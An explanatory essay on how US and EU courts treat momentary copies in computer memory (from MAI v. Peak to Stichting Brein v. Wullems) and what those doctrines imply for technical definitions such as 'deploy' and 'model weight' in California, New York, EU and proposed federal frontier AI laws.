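# Transient-Copy Doctrines and the Technical Definitions in Frontier AI Legislation

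## Momentary machine states and the terms of frontier AI statutes

Transient-copy doctrines are the rules courts use to decide whether data that exists in a machine for only a moment has legal consequences. The best-known ones come from copyright, where judges had to decide whether loading a program into a computer's memory makes a copy of it. Judges in wiretapping, evidence and criminal cases have faced the same problem, such as whether someone intercepted an email that was stored on a server for a second, or possessed a picture that a web browser saved automatically.

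Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have placed duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Those duties depend on technical terms such as "train", "deploy" and "model weight", which describe events inside computers that can last for weeks or for less than a thousandth of a second. The drafters of AI statutes, and the judges who will read them, therefore face the question of how the law should treat momentary machine states, which copyright courts have worked on for decades.

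An ordinary transaction shows the problem. A company in California (the developer) trains a large AI model and sends the finished model to a company that rents out computers (the cloud host), which loads it onto machines in New York. A customer in France types a question and reads the answer a few seconds later.

That transaction creates many short-lived states. Training produces a great many versions of the model, each overwriting the last. Pieces of the model pass through network equipment on the way to New York. The host's machines then hold a working copy that disappears if the power fails. Equipment along the route briefly stores the customer's question, intermediate calculations are created and discarded while the model generates the answer, and the answer may stay on the customer's laptop after the page is closed.

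It is unclear which of these states should have legal consequences. The open questions include whether the host now possesses the model, whether the developer deployed it when the host loaded it or only when the customer could ask a question, and whether anything happened in France. It would be absurd to attach a duty to every state on the list, but no better to ignore them all, because everything the customer paid for took place in working memory.

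### Where data sits, and for how long

Disk storage, now usually flash chips, keeps its contents for years without power. Working memory, or RAM, is far faster, but most RAM holds each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware rewrites every charge roughly every 64 milliseconds. Without power, the contents usually fade within seconds. A processor cannot calculate directly on a file on disk, so running any program begins with copying all or part of it into RAM.

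A buffer is memory that temporarily holds data passing between two devices that work at different speeds, such as a network cable and a processor. New data continually overwrites the old. A cache stores copies of data nearby because the system will probably need them again. Some caches inside a processor replace their contents in millionths of a second, while a browser's cached images may stay on disk for weeks.

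Whether data is in RAM or on disk is a weaker guide to how long it lasts than one might expect. A server that runs for three months without a restart can hold the same program in RAM the whole time. When RAM runs short, an operating system may write some of the data there to disk, normally without the owner's knowledge. Deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, and the old data remains until something overwrites it.

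### Weights, training and inference

The AI models these statutes cover consist mainly of model weights, the learned numbers that suitable software uses to run a trained model. Suppose the developer's model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. To answer questions quickly, however, the host has to keep all of the weights in the memory of specialised chips. A chip with 192 gigabytes of memory has room for less than a fifth of them, so the host splits the weights across at least six chips. No single chip holds the whole model, but the chips together may hold it for weeks and answer millions of questions without reloading it.

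Training is the process that sets or changes the weights. The software runs a batch of data through the model, measures the error in the model's predictions, and calculates for every weight which small change would reduce that error. Then it makes the changes and starts again with the next batch. In its simplest form the step is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η·g(t)

where w(t) is the full set of weights after t steps, g(t) is the gradient (the list of calculated directions, one for each weight) and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A large run may repeat this hundreds of thousands of times. The new weights overwrite the old ones in memory, so most intermediate versions last seconds. Every so often the developer saves one to disk, a so-called checkpoint, in case the machines crash. The number of arithmetic operations that a statute counts towards its threshold is the training compute,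 and a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more of it than the threshold allows.

Inference means running a trained model to produce an output. The host's software splits the customer's question into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and passes them through the model's layers in sequence. Each layer combines its input with its own weights and produces intermediate numbers, called activations, for the next layer. The model produces its answer one token at a time. To avoid repeating earlier arithmetic for every new token, the software stores some intermediate results in a key-value cache, which lasts until the answer is complete and sometimes much longer if the host expects a follow-up question. The weights themselves do not change. The customer has inference access, which is the ability to obtain a model's outputs without holding its weights.

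Training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, the model produces answers, a scoring program grades them, and the grades determine the next change to the weights. The chips do the same work to produce one of these practice answers as they do to answer a customer, and only the developer's use of the result differs.

### How a definition goes wrong

Regulatory statutes impose duties on certain kinds of people when they do certain acts, and California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has several such rules. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Whether and when this duty applies depends on the definitions of "frontier developer" and "deploy." If making the model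 available to the cloud host is already deployment, the report is due before the weights reach New York. If deployment begins only with the first customer, the developer has longer.

One way a definition can fail is by being evadable, meaning that a regulated party can escape it by changing technical form while keeping the same function. For example, a statute might require strict security from anyone who "stores" a frontier model's weights, and define storing as writing them to a disk. A host could then stream the weights over the network straight into its chips' memory and run the model for three months without "storing" them, even though a thief who broke into its machines would find the same weights.

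An overbroad definition covers routine acts that the legislature had no reason to regulate. Suppose lawmakers amend the statute to cover the host by defining storing as holding any part of the weights on any device for any length of time. The statute would then also cover a telephone company whose router held a few thousand weights for a millionth of a second in transit. Extending the definition to the host can easily make it overbroad because the router and the host's chips both hold weights in volatile memory, and differ only in how many weights they hold, for how long and for what purpose.

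A company evades a statute when it does what lawmakers meant to regulate but escapes on a technicality. A small company outside SB 53 is not evading it, because California's legislature wrote into the act that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The legislature also acknowledged that those companies' models might one day need further legislation.

When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Breadth and vagueness are separate faults, but they tend to occur together, because a developer that cannot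 tell whether a term covers an act has to behave as though it does.

### Four laws, as of December 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The law covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Only large frontier developers, those whose revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must meet its heaviest duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework.

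New York's RAISE Act is law but does not yet bind anyone. Governor Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the codified definitions in the New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) take effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a registration portal for large frontier developers opened on November 10 and that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later.

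The final New York act uses California's two tiers of developer and the same revenue threshold. Under the bill text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and, within 72 hours, report critical safety incidents, so Chip Dispatch's description of the act as covering companies with more than $500 million in revenue is too narrow. The act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities for their academic research. It applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, but its definitions do not include "operating". In the running example, a Californian developer may fall under New York law only because the host chose a New York data centre.

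The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. They cover providers, roughly those who develop such a model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. A Californian company that sells access to customers in France is therefore covered. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, and those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15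 million. The Commission's AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028.

**The FRONTIER Act** (H.R. 9925) is a pending bill in the US House of Representatives, sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its last action as referral to two committees on July 23, 2026, the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. It would cover any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a frontier model or begun to, with two higher tiers for companies that spend at least $1 billion or $10 billion on AI development over three years and also meet a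 revenue test. Even if the bill dies in committee, its wording shows what a national definition might look like. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on the same subjects, and it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law among its targets.

New York copied California's definitions of "deploy" and "model weight" word for word, and the House bill keeps their substance, so a loophole in California's definitions is likely to exist in New York's and perhaps in the House bill's. All three texts also define frontier developers in terms of training, so the cloud host in the example, which holds a complete working copy of the weights, has no duties under any of them unless it trains frontier models itself, as some cloud companies do.

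Each text provides some way to revise its terms. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must favour definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a company work out before training whether they cover it. Its review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not those of "deploy" or "model weight". New York's new oversight office may adopt regulations, and from 2028 it will propose amendments in an annual report. Under the House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a Commerce Department official could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. Raising a threshold could narrow the bill's coverage if it was too broad, but would not stop developers from evading the threshold.

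## When data in memory is a copy: the American test

US copyright law gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their works "in copies", and anyone who makes a copy without permission infringes that right unless a defence applies. It is usually obvious what counts as a copy of a printed book, but a program in RAM is harder to classify because people can run it and read its output, yet it disappears when the power goes off.

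Section 101 of the Copyright Act of 1976 defines "copies" as "material objects" in which a work is "fixed", using any technology, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A work is fixed if its form is "sufficiently permanent or stable" for people to perceive, reproduce or communicate it "for a period of more than transitory duration". Lawyers call this requirement fixation. Congress never specified how long a "transitory duration" is, so courts have had to decide when a work lasts too briefly to count as fixed.

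According to Perzanowski's *Fixing RAM Copies* (2010), the House committee that reported on the bill in 1976 wrote that the definition would exclude "purely evanescent or transient" reproductions, such as works "captured momentarily in the 'memory' of a computer". The committee may have thought all computer memory was momentary, or it may have meant only data that stays in memory for a moment. Perzanowski warns against treating the remark as decisive, since the same Congress deferred most questions about computers to a commission.

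The definition also has two uses. An author needs a fixed work to get a federal copyright, and a defendant must have made a fixed copy to infringe the reproduction right. Perzanowski writes that Congress drafted the definition with copyright eligibility in mind. A broad reading protects more authors, but it also makes more people infringers when applied to the reproduction right.

### Repair technicians and the error log

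The leading case on RAM, *MAI Systems Corp. v. Peak Computer, Inc.* (1993), arose from a dispute over computer repairs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided it. MAI made computers and the operating system that ran them, and earned money from servicing both. Peak, a small competitor, maintained MAI computers for more than a hundred clients in Southern California. MAI's customer service manager and three other employees had moved to Peak, and some customers had followed.

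MAI's licences let customers run the software for their own data processing but gave no rights to outside technicians. When a Peak technician switched on a customer's machine to find a fault, the operating system loaded into RAM, as it did at every startup, and the technician could read its error log. MAI argued that this loading made a copy the licence did not allow. Peak answered that the software in RAM was not fixed.

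The Ninth Circuit sided with MAI, mainly because of the error log. The judges reasoned that if a technician could read the log and diagnose the fault, the program in RAM must have been stable enough for someone to perceive it. Peak had also offered no specific facts to the contrary, and argument alone is not enough to avoid summary judgment (a ruling without a trial). The judges acknowledged that they had found no earlier case holding that loading software into RAM makes a copy, and they called their authorities "somewhat troubling" because those sources did not distinguish RAM from hard disks and other permanent storage.

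The judges ended with a broad rule that loading software into RAM creates a copy because the copy there can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". They had quoted the whole definition earlier in the opinion, but here they left out the words about transitory duration, and they made no finding on how long the program had stayed in memory.

Three weeks later, MAI wrote to other independent repair firms and demanded that they stop loading its software. Seven of them sued under antitrust law, and MAI countersued for infringement. MAI controlled about 90% of a service market worth more than $50 million a year, so a win on copyright would have left its customers with few other repair firms to choose from. The federal trial court's decision, *Advanced Computer Services of Michigan, Inc. v. MAI Systems Corporation* (Eastern District of Virginia, 1994), is the first of these decisions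 to consider seriously how long data stays in memory.

The repair firms argued that a program in RAM is not a "material object" because it is only a collection of electrical charges. Judge Ellis rejected this because Congress had extended copyright to computer programs in 1980, and people can perceive a program only through a machine. The firms also argued that the program was too short-lived to be fixed, since it vanished when the computer was turned off. Ellis thought this point helped MAI. He wrote that if somebody left the computer on for months or years, the program in RAM would be "essentially permanent", but that if somebody turned it off within seconds or fractions of a second of loading, the program "arguably would be too ephemeral" to count as fixed.

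Ellis declined to say where the line falls between those cases. The technicians kept MAI's software loaded for minutes or longer, which he held was long enough. His test therefore depends on how long people actually keep the data in memory, regardless of the type of chip. He noted that the hardware must keep refreshing the charges in most RAM, but he at least implicitly timed the program as a single thing that lasted as long as the computer stayed on. If he had treated each refresh as a new copy, almost nothing in ordinary RAM would be fixed.

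### Photographs on their way through a website

Ten years later the question came up for a company that handled other people's data, in *CoStar Group v. LoopNet, Inc.* (2004). The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for a region that includes Virginia and Maryland, decided the case. CoStar owned the copyright in a large collection of photographs of commercial buildings, and LoopNet ran a website where property brokers posted listings. Some brokers uploaded CoStar's photographs without permission. By September 2001 CoStar had found more than 300 of them on the site, which held about 33,000 pictures.

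Each photograph went into the RAM of a LoopNet computer, where an employee looked at it, usually for a few seconds. The employee deleted it if it did not show commercial property or if it carried an obvious copyright notice. Otherwise the employee clicked "accept", and the system put the photograph on the broker's page. CoStar claimed that LoopNet had itself copied the photographs and was directly liable whether or not it knew the photographs were infringing.

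The majority ruled for LoopNet, mainly because it found no volitional conduct. It held that direct infringement requires a person to cause the copying, and that owning an automatic system other people use to make copies is not enough. It compared LoopNet to a shop owner whose customers operate the photocopier, and the employee's glance at each photograph to a guard at the door who turns away customers with obviously copyrighted material. Judge Gregory dissented, writing that the process was neither automatic nor passive because a LoopNet employee decided whether each photograph appeared on the site. All the judges left open indirect liability, which requires more, such as knowledge of the infringement.

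The majority's other reason was that a company running a conduit for its users' data "hardly 'copies'" that data, as Judge Niemeyer put it, in the sense of fixing it for more than transitory duration. Data may pass through the company's RAM, but only as an automatic response to a user's request, much as a telephone company carries a conversation. Niemeyer accepted the *MAI* ruling for someone who loads software onto a computer, because the software then works for the computer or its owner. He concluded that "transitory duration" is "both a qualitative and quantitative characterization". On this reading, a court should ask how long the data stayed and whether it was on its way to somewhere else.

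In *CoStar Reopens Settled Fixation Issue in Online Digital Environment* (2005), the lawyer Mitchell Zimmerman called this a "little-noticed and as yet un-cited alternative holding" that undermined a previously unbroken line of RAM cases. The holding was an alternative because LoopNet had already won on volitional conduct.

It is hard to tell how far the ruling reaches. Niemeyer's reasoning is about transmission, and even there he wrote only that temporary copies "would appear not to be" fixed. But he then applied his conclusion to hosted photographs, which stay on the site as long as the listing does, and that could be months. If a picture that anyone can view for months is still transitory because it belongs to a customer, duration hardly matters. It seems safer to rely on the ruling for data in transit.

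### A tenth of a second of television

In 2006, the cable television company Cablevision announced a service that would let subscribers record programmes from home onto hard disks in the company's own facilities. According to the Second Circuit's decision in *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008), Cablevision split off a second copy of its incoming stream and sent it through two buffers. The first held no more than 1.2 seconds of programming at any time, and the second, on the recording server, held no more than 0.1 seconds of each channel. The server checked whether any subscriber wanted to record the programme. If so, the data moved on towards a disk, and if not, the next tenth of a second overwrote it.

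Both buffers ran all the time, whether or not anyone had asked for a recording, so nobody disputed that Cablevision itself filled them. Television networks and film studios sued, arguing that the buffers made copies. They also sued over the lasting recordings on the disks, where the dispute was over who had made them. The trial judge, Denny Chin, agreed with them about the buffers. He reasoned that the data in the buffers could be reproduced because the system went on to reproduce it, and that together the buffers reproduced everything Cablevision showed.

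The appeals court reversed, reading the definition of "fixed" as imposing two requirements. The work must be in a medium from which someone can perceive or reproduce it (the embodiment requirement), and it must stay there for more than transitory duration (the duration requirement). Chin had looked only at embodiment. The court thought the Copyright Office had done the same in a 2001 report, which treated a work as fixed unless it appears so fleetingly that nobody can copy it. On that view, the words about transitory duration would add nothing to the statute.

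The Second Circuit reconciled its ruling with the earlier California case, *MAI*, by assuming that the program there had been in RAM "for at least several minutes" and that the parties had never argued about duration. It therefore took *MAI* to mean that loading a program into RAM can create a copy, not that it always does. It also approved of Judge Ellis's contrast between seconds and minutes. Perzanowski finds this reading too charitable, because the *MAI* opinion contains no findings on duration and its key statements are general. He suspects that the Second Circuit judges preferred to play down a conflict with another circuit. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Second Circuit case after the federal government advised it that the two decisions did not really conflict.

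The Second Circuit found that the programmes were embodied in the buffers, since every second of each programme passed through them, one piece at a time. It might have found otherwise if the buffers had held only a single second of a much longer work. But no bit of data stayed for more than 1.2 seconds, and the system automatically overwrote each one as soon as it had processed it. The studios replied only that the data lasted long enough for Cablevision to reproduce it, an argument the court had already rejected. The court therefore held that the buffered data were not copies, but stressed that other facts could change the answer.

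The judges added the pieces together to decide whether a work was in the buffer but, without explaining why, timed each piece separately to decide how long it was there. Some part of an hour-long programme is in memory for the whole hour it takes to pass through, so a court that timed the programme would have got an hour. Under the judges' approach, a company can process an entire work without copying it if its system discards each piece quickly enough, so the definition can be evaded in a way that the broad California rule cannot.

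### Congress's repair, and a critic of both rules

Congress had already dealt with the original dispute by the time of the Cablevision case. In 1998 it added section 117(c) to the Copyright Act, which lets the owner or lessee of a computer start it, or have someone else start it, for maintenance or repair, even though this copies software into RAM. The computer must already lawfully contain an authorised copy of the software, and the new copy must be used for nothing else and destroyed as soon as the work is done. The exemption covers only copies that result solely from starting the machine, so it does not cover a separate diagnostic program that a technician loads from a disk, as the Virginia technicians had sometimes done.

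Congress did not change the definition of "fixed", so section 117(c) helps only repair firms. The same 1998 law protected network companies, on conditions, from liability for material passing through their systems. Some have read these exemptions as approval of the rule that loading into RAM is copying, since there is no need to exempt something that was never a copy. Perzanowski argues that Congress recognised what the courts had done without endorsing it. The Senate committee described section 117(c) as a minor clarification "necessary in light of judicial decisions". Neither inference settles how long data must stay in memory to count as a copy, because a repair lasts for minutes and a packet stays in a router for far less.

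Perzanowski mainly objects to how later courts read the California decision. On a cautious reading, data in RAM can be a copy when the facts satisfy the definition. Most courts instead adopted what he calls the hard version, in which everything in RAM is a copy, and one court found infringement possible despite "only the briefest of existence in a computer's RAM". The hard version is at least predictable, because a software company knows that every load into RAM makes a copy.

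He also considers it far too broad. Nobody can use a digital work without loading it into memory, so a right to control copying becomes a right to control reading. A cinema with a licence to show a film could infringe by using a digital projector, and someone who receives an e-book as a gift could infringe by opening it. Defences such as fair use would protect some of these users, but he doubts they would protect all of them.

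Perzanowski thinks the Cablevision decision fits the statute better but gives little help in predicting the next case. The judges found 1.2 seconds too short without saying how long would be enough, and they mentioned the automatic overwriting without explaining whether it mattered in itself or only because it kept the time short. In 2009 a federal court in New York relied on their remark about several minutes to find a copy where software had stayed in RAM for between several minutes and several hours. That still leaves the wide range between 1.2 seconds and several minutes unsettled. Perzanowski proposes that courts also consider what the data in RAM is for and whether it can replace an ordinary copy.

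### One manual, four lengths of time

The table applies each court's test to a copyrighted repair manual that an engineering firm loads into its server's RAM, where the system automatically overwrites it after 0.1 seconds, 1.2 seconds, ten minutes or a month. The Fourth Circuit's test has two columns because its answer also depends on whose purposes the data serves. The second column assumes that a network company holds the same manual while transmitting it to a customer.

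| Time in memory | Ninth Circuit, hard version | Eastern District of Virginia | Fourth Circuit, firm's own use | Fourth Circuit, in transit for a customer | Second Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Copy | Arguably not | Unclear | Not a copy | Not a copy |
| 1.2 seconds | Copy | Arguably not | Unclear | Not a copy | Not a copy |
| Ten minutes | Copy | Copy | Copy | Probably not | Probably a copy |
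| One month | Copy | Copy | Copy | Possibly not | Copy |

The courts agree about a firm that keeps the manual for its own use for ten minutes or more, but they disagree about very short periods and about data that a company holds for someone else. The "possibly not" for a month in transit comes from Judge Niemeyer's remarks about hosting, and another court might well refuse to follow them that far.

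### Works in training batches

Training a model puts many works into memory for short periods. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, describes how developers first download a dataset and copy it to fast storage. During training, works or large parts of them are "temporarily reproduced as they are 'shown' to the model in batches". The Office concluded that these copies "may persist long enough to infringe", depending on the model and on the developer's hardware and software. It cited both the California and Cablevision decisions without choosing between them.

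Suppose each training step takes five seconds, and the software loads the next batch while the chips are still working on the current one. Each text then spends about ten seconds in memory before something overwrites it. Under the hard version of the California rule, that is a copy. Judge Ellis's remark about "seconds" suggests that it is not. The Second Circuit's test gives no clear answer, because ten seconds is well over 1.2 seconds and well short of several minutes, although the automatic overwriting would help the developer. The Fourth Circuit's reasoning would probably hurt the developer, which, unlike a telephone company, chooses the texts and uses them to build its own product.

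Embodiment raises a further difficulty when a work is split across training examples. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Meta trained its Llama 3 models on examples of between about 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, the longest of which could hold an entire novel. With shorter examples, a developer that shuffles its data may train the model on consecutive passages of a novel days apart. Every part of the novel still passes through memory, as every second of television did at Cablevision, but not in order or continuously. A court would have to decide whether that is still the same work in the same buffer.

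The developer's software settings may matter more than any of this. Developers can cache the dataset in RAM to avoid rereading it from storage, and the texts may then stay there for the whole run. That would be a copy under every one of these tests. The legal status of the batches would then depend on an engineering choice, even though the resulting model could be identical with or without the cache.

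Whether data in memory counts as a copy has mattered little in practice, because AI developers have usually already saved the same works to disk. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that the temporary copies may be insignificant compared with the others, and that deleting the dataset after training does not undo the copying. Whether the finished weights contain copies is a separate dispute.

### Why the lawsuits turn on fair use

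Since copying is usually easy to prove, developers have mostly relied on fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying after a court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Fair use was the most contentious subject in the roughly 10,000 comments the Copyright Office received, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues*. *5 Takeaways from the Copyright Office's Report on Generative AI Training*, published by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, describes it as central to about forty lawsuits pending in May 2025.

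On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The start-up in the case, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.* (2026), had built a search engine for legal research. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it and took many of their questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. ROSS did not deny on appeal that its contractors had copied the headnotes, so the judges had no reason to discuss fixation.

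They decided instead that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that ROSS's use was not fair because ROSS meant to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The ruling upheld a partial judgment covering 2,243 headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court's treatment of both issues. The decision may be a weak guide for chatbot developers, since ROSS's system returned passages from existing court opinions and generated no text.

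Fixation would matter again if a developer streamed works from the internet straight into its chips' memory and never saved them. The developer could then cite the Cablevision decision to argue that it had made no copies and so did not need fair use. In California, that argument would have to overcome the Ninth Circuit's decision in MAI v. Peak, which binds the federal trial courts there. The Ninth Circuit held that software loaded into memory was fixed, because a technician could load it and then read the computer's error log.

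## The European rule: every copy counts, some are exempt

An American court must first decide whether a short-lived copy counts as a copy at all. Under EU law it nearly always does, and the argument is about whether an exemption covers it. Article 2 of Directive 2001/29, which every member state had to write into its own law, gives authors control over reproduction of their works, "temporary or permanent" and "in whole or in part". The article has no equivalent of the American requirement that a copy last for more than a "transitory duration". The Second Circuit held that a tenth of a second of television in a buffer was not a copy, but it can be one under EU law.

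If Article 2 stood alone, anyone who opened a web page without permission would infringe. Article 5(1) prevents this by exempting some temporary reproductions, and it is the only exception in the directive that every member state must adopt. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law when national courts send it questions, reads the article as five conditions. A copy must meet all of them:

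1. The copy is temporary.
2. It is transient, meaning that it lasts only as long as a technical process needs it, or incidental, meaning that it is a by-product with no separate existence or purpose.
3. It is an integral and essential part of a technological process.
4. Its sole purpose is to let an intermediary transmit the work in a network between other people, or to make a lawful use of the work possible.
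5. It has no independent economic significance, so nobody gains anything from the copy beyond what the transmission or the lawful use already brings.

Article 5(5) adds the three-step test, under which exceptions apply only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and do not unreasonably harm its owner. The CJEU reads the five conditions strictly because the exemption departs from the rule that copying needs permission. The directive's preamble says the exemption should cover browsing and caching if they meet the conditions. It also treats a use as lawful if the owner has authorised it or the law does not restrict it. Only the words "temporary" and "transient" concern time, and the directive sets no duration for either.

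### Eleven words on a sheet of paper

Infopaq, a Danish company, monitored newspapers for its clients and told them when certain words appeared. Its staff scanned the pages, and software turned each scan into a text file and deleted the scan. The software then searched the text for the client's word, saved each hit with the five words before and after it, and deleted the text file. An employee then printed the eleven-word extracts. The Danish newspaper publishers' association thought Infopaq needed permission for this process, and Infopaq went to court to establish that it did not.

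In *Infopaq International v. Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), the CJEU held that copying eleven words can amount to reproducing part of a work. Copyright doesn't protect single words, but an author's choice, order and combination of words can be original. The CJEU left it to the Danish courts to decide whether these extracts were original. It also considered that Infopaq's system captured a new extract each time a search word came up, so several search words could together recover long passages of the same article.

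The judges then held that a copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the process needs and the system deletes it automatically, because a person might not delete it. The scans and text files could pass this test, but the printed sheet could not, because paper lasts until somebody throws it away. Because of this last step, Infopaq needed the publishers' permission.

When the dispute returned to the CJEU, the court accepted in 2012 that a person may start and finish a technological process, as Infopaq's employees did when they fed pages into the scanner. It also explained that temporary copies have independent economic significance, and so lose the exemption, if a company can profit from exploiting the copies themselves or if making them changes the work. Temporary copies usually save time or money, but that does not disqualify them if the saving is part of the lawful use.

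### Football in a decoder's memory

Karen Murphy ran a pub in Portsmouth and showed Premier League matches with a Greek decoder card, which was cheaper than a British subscription. The league argued, among other things, that the decoder's memory and the television screen reproduced its works. Both hold only small fragments of a broadcast at a time and constantly replace them with new ones.

In *Football Association Premier League v. QC Leisure*, decided together with *Murphy v. Media Protection Services* (2011), the CJEU held that fragments existing at the same moment reproduce part of a work if together they contain some of the author's original expression. The Second Circuit had instead added up everything that passed through Cablevision's buffers. So the European rule also excludes very small pieces, but the test is how much of the work is in memory at once, not how long it stays there.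 The exclusion is narrow, because even a single video frame or eleven words may be original.

The CJEU held that the copies met all five conditions. Receiving the broadcasts and watching them in private was lawful because neither EU nor British law restricted it, and the fragments in the decoder had no value apart from that reception. But the exemption did not cover showing the matches in Murphy's pub, which communicated the league's protected works, such as its anthem and graphics, to the public and so needed permission.

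### Pages on screen and in the browser's cache

Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, sent its clients reports with headlines, short extracts and links to news articles. The clients included public relations firms. Their trade association accepted that they needed a licence to receive the reports by email, but disputed that they needed one merely to read them on Meltwater's website. The Newspaper Licensing Agency, which collected fees for publishers, replied that reading a website makes copies on the screen and in the browser's cache.

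The UK Supreme Court, then still bound by EU law, thought that the readers needed no licence but referred the question because it affected internet users across Europe. The CJEU agreed in *Public Relations Consultants Association v. Newspaper Licensing Agency* (2014). It called the on-screen copy transient because the copy lasts only as long as the process of viewing the page, and the computer deletes it when the reader leaves. On this reasoning, the copy is transient even if the reader leaves the page open all day.

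Cached copies were harder to exempt, because they stay after the reader has moved on. The CJEU held that they were incidental, without calling them transient, because a reader can create them only by viewing the site and they have no purpose apart from that. They were also temporary, because the browser normally replaces them after a time that depends on the size of the cache and how much the reader browses. Although a browser can display a page without caching it, the judges thought caching essential because the internet could not otherwise handle the volume of traffic. The publishers did not lose much from the ruling, because the website still needed their permission to post the articles.

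Under the 2014 decision, a copy that outlives its immediate purpose can still be exempt if it is a true by-product, though a company might have expected otherwise after *Infopaq*.

### The same stream from an unlawful source

Jack Wullems sold a media player in the Netherlands that came with add-ons linking to streaming sites, some of which had no permission to show their films. He advertised it as a way to watch films and series without paying. Stichting Brein, a Dutch anti-piracy group, sued him, and one question was whether viewers infringed copyright through the temporary copies that streaming makes on the player.

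A stream from a pirate site passes through the player's memory in the same way as one from a licensed service, and disappears just as quickly and automatically. But in *Stichting Brein v. Wullems* (2017), the CJEU held that the exemption did not apply to the pirate stream. Buyers of the player deliberately chose a free and unauthorised source, so the use was not lawful, and such viewing would normally reduce paid transactions, which harms the works' ordinary exploitation. Because the court stressed that buyers knew what they were doing, there is some doubt about whether the exemption covers a viewer who opens an unlawful stream by accident. For everyone else, the copy's legal status depends on where the data came from, and examining the player's memory would not show this.

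### The first generative AI case

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a regional court in Budapest referred four questions to the CJEU, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. Like Company does not claim copyright in the articles (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). It relies on the press publishers' right, which a 2019 directive created to give publishers control over how internet companies use their publications online. That right uses Article 2's concept of reproduction, so the ruling is likely to matter for ordinary copyright too.

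Google invoked both Article 5(1) and a newer exception for text and data mining, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*. The Grand Chamber, a large panel that hears especially important cases, held a hearing on March 10, 2026. Preiss (2026), *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges*, reported that Google's lawyers told the judges that Gemini does not store or reproduce protected articles. Judge Octavia Spineanu-Matei asked whether Google accepted that a chatbot might memorise text. According to Courthouse News, Google's lawyer acknowledged that this cannot be completely ruled out with a statistical system, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles.

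Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on November 3, 2026. An advocate general is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges before they decide, which does not bind them. The judges had not ruled by late November, when Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), the CJEU had set no date for its judgment.

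The opinion carries less weight on training than on the chatbot's answers. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) calls training the "hypothetical part" of the case and the answers the "relevant part". He warns that his views on the hypothetical matters will sometimes be only provisional, and that he may refine them in later cases.

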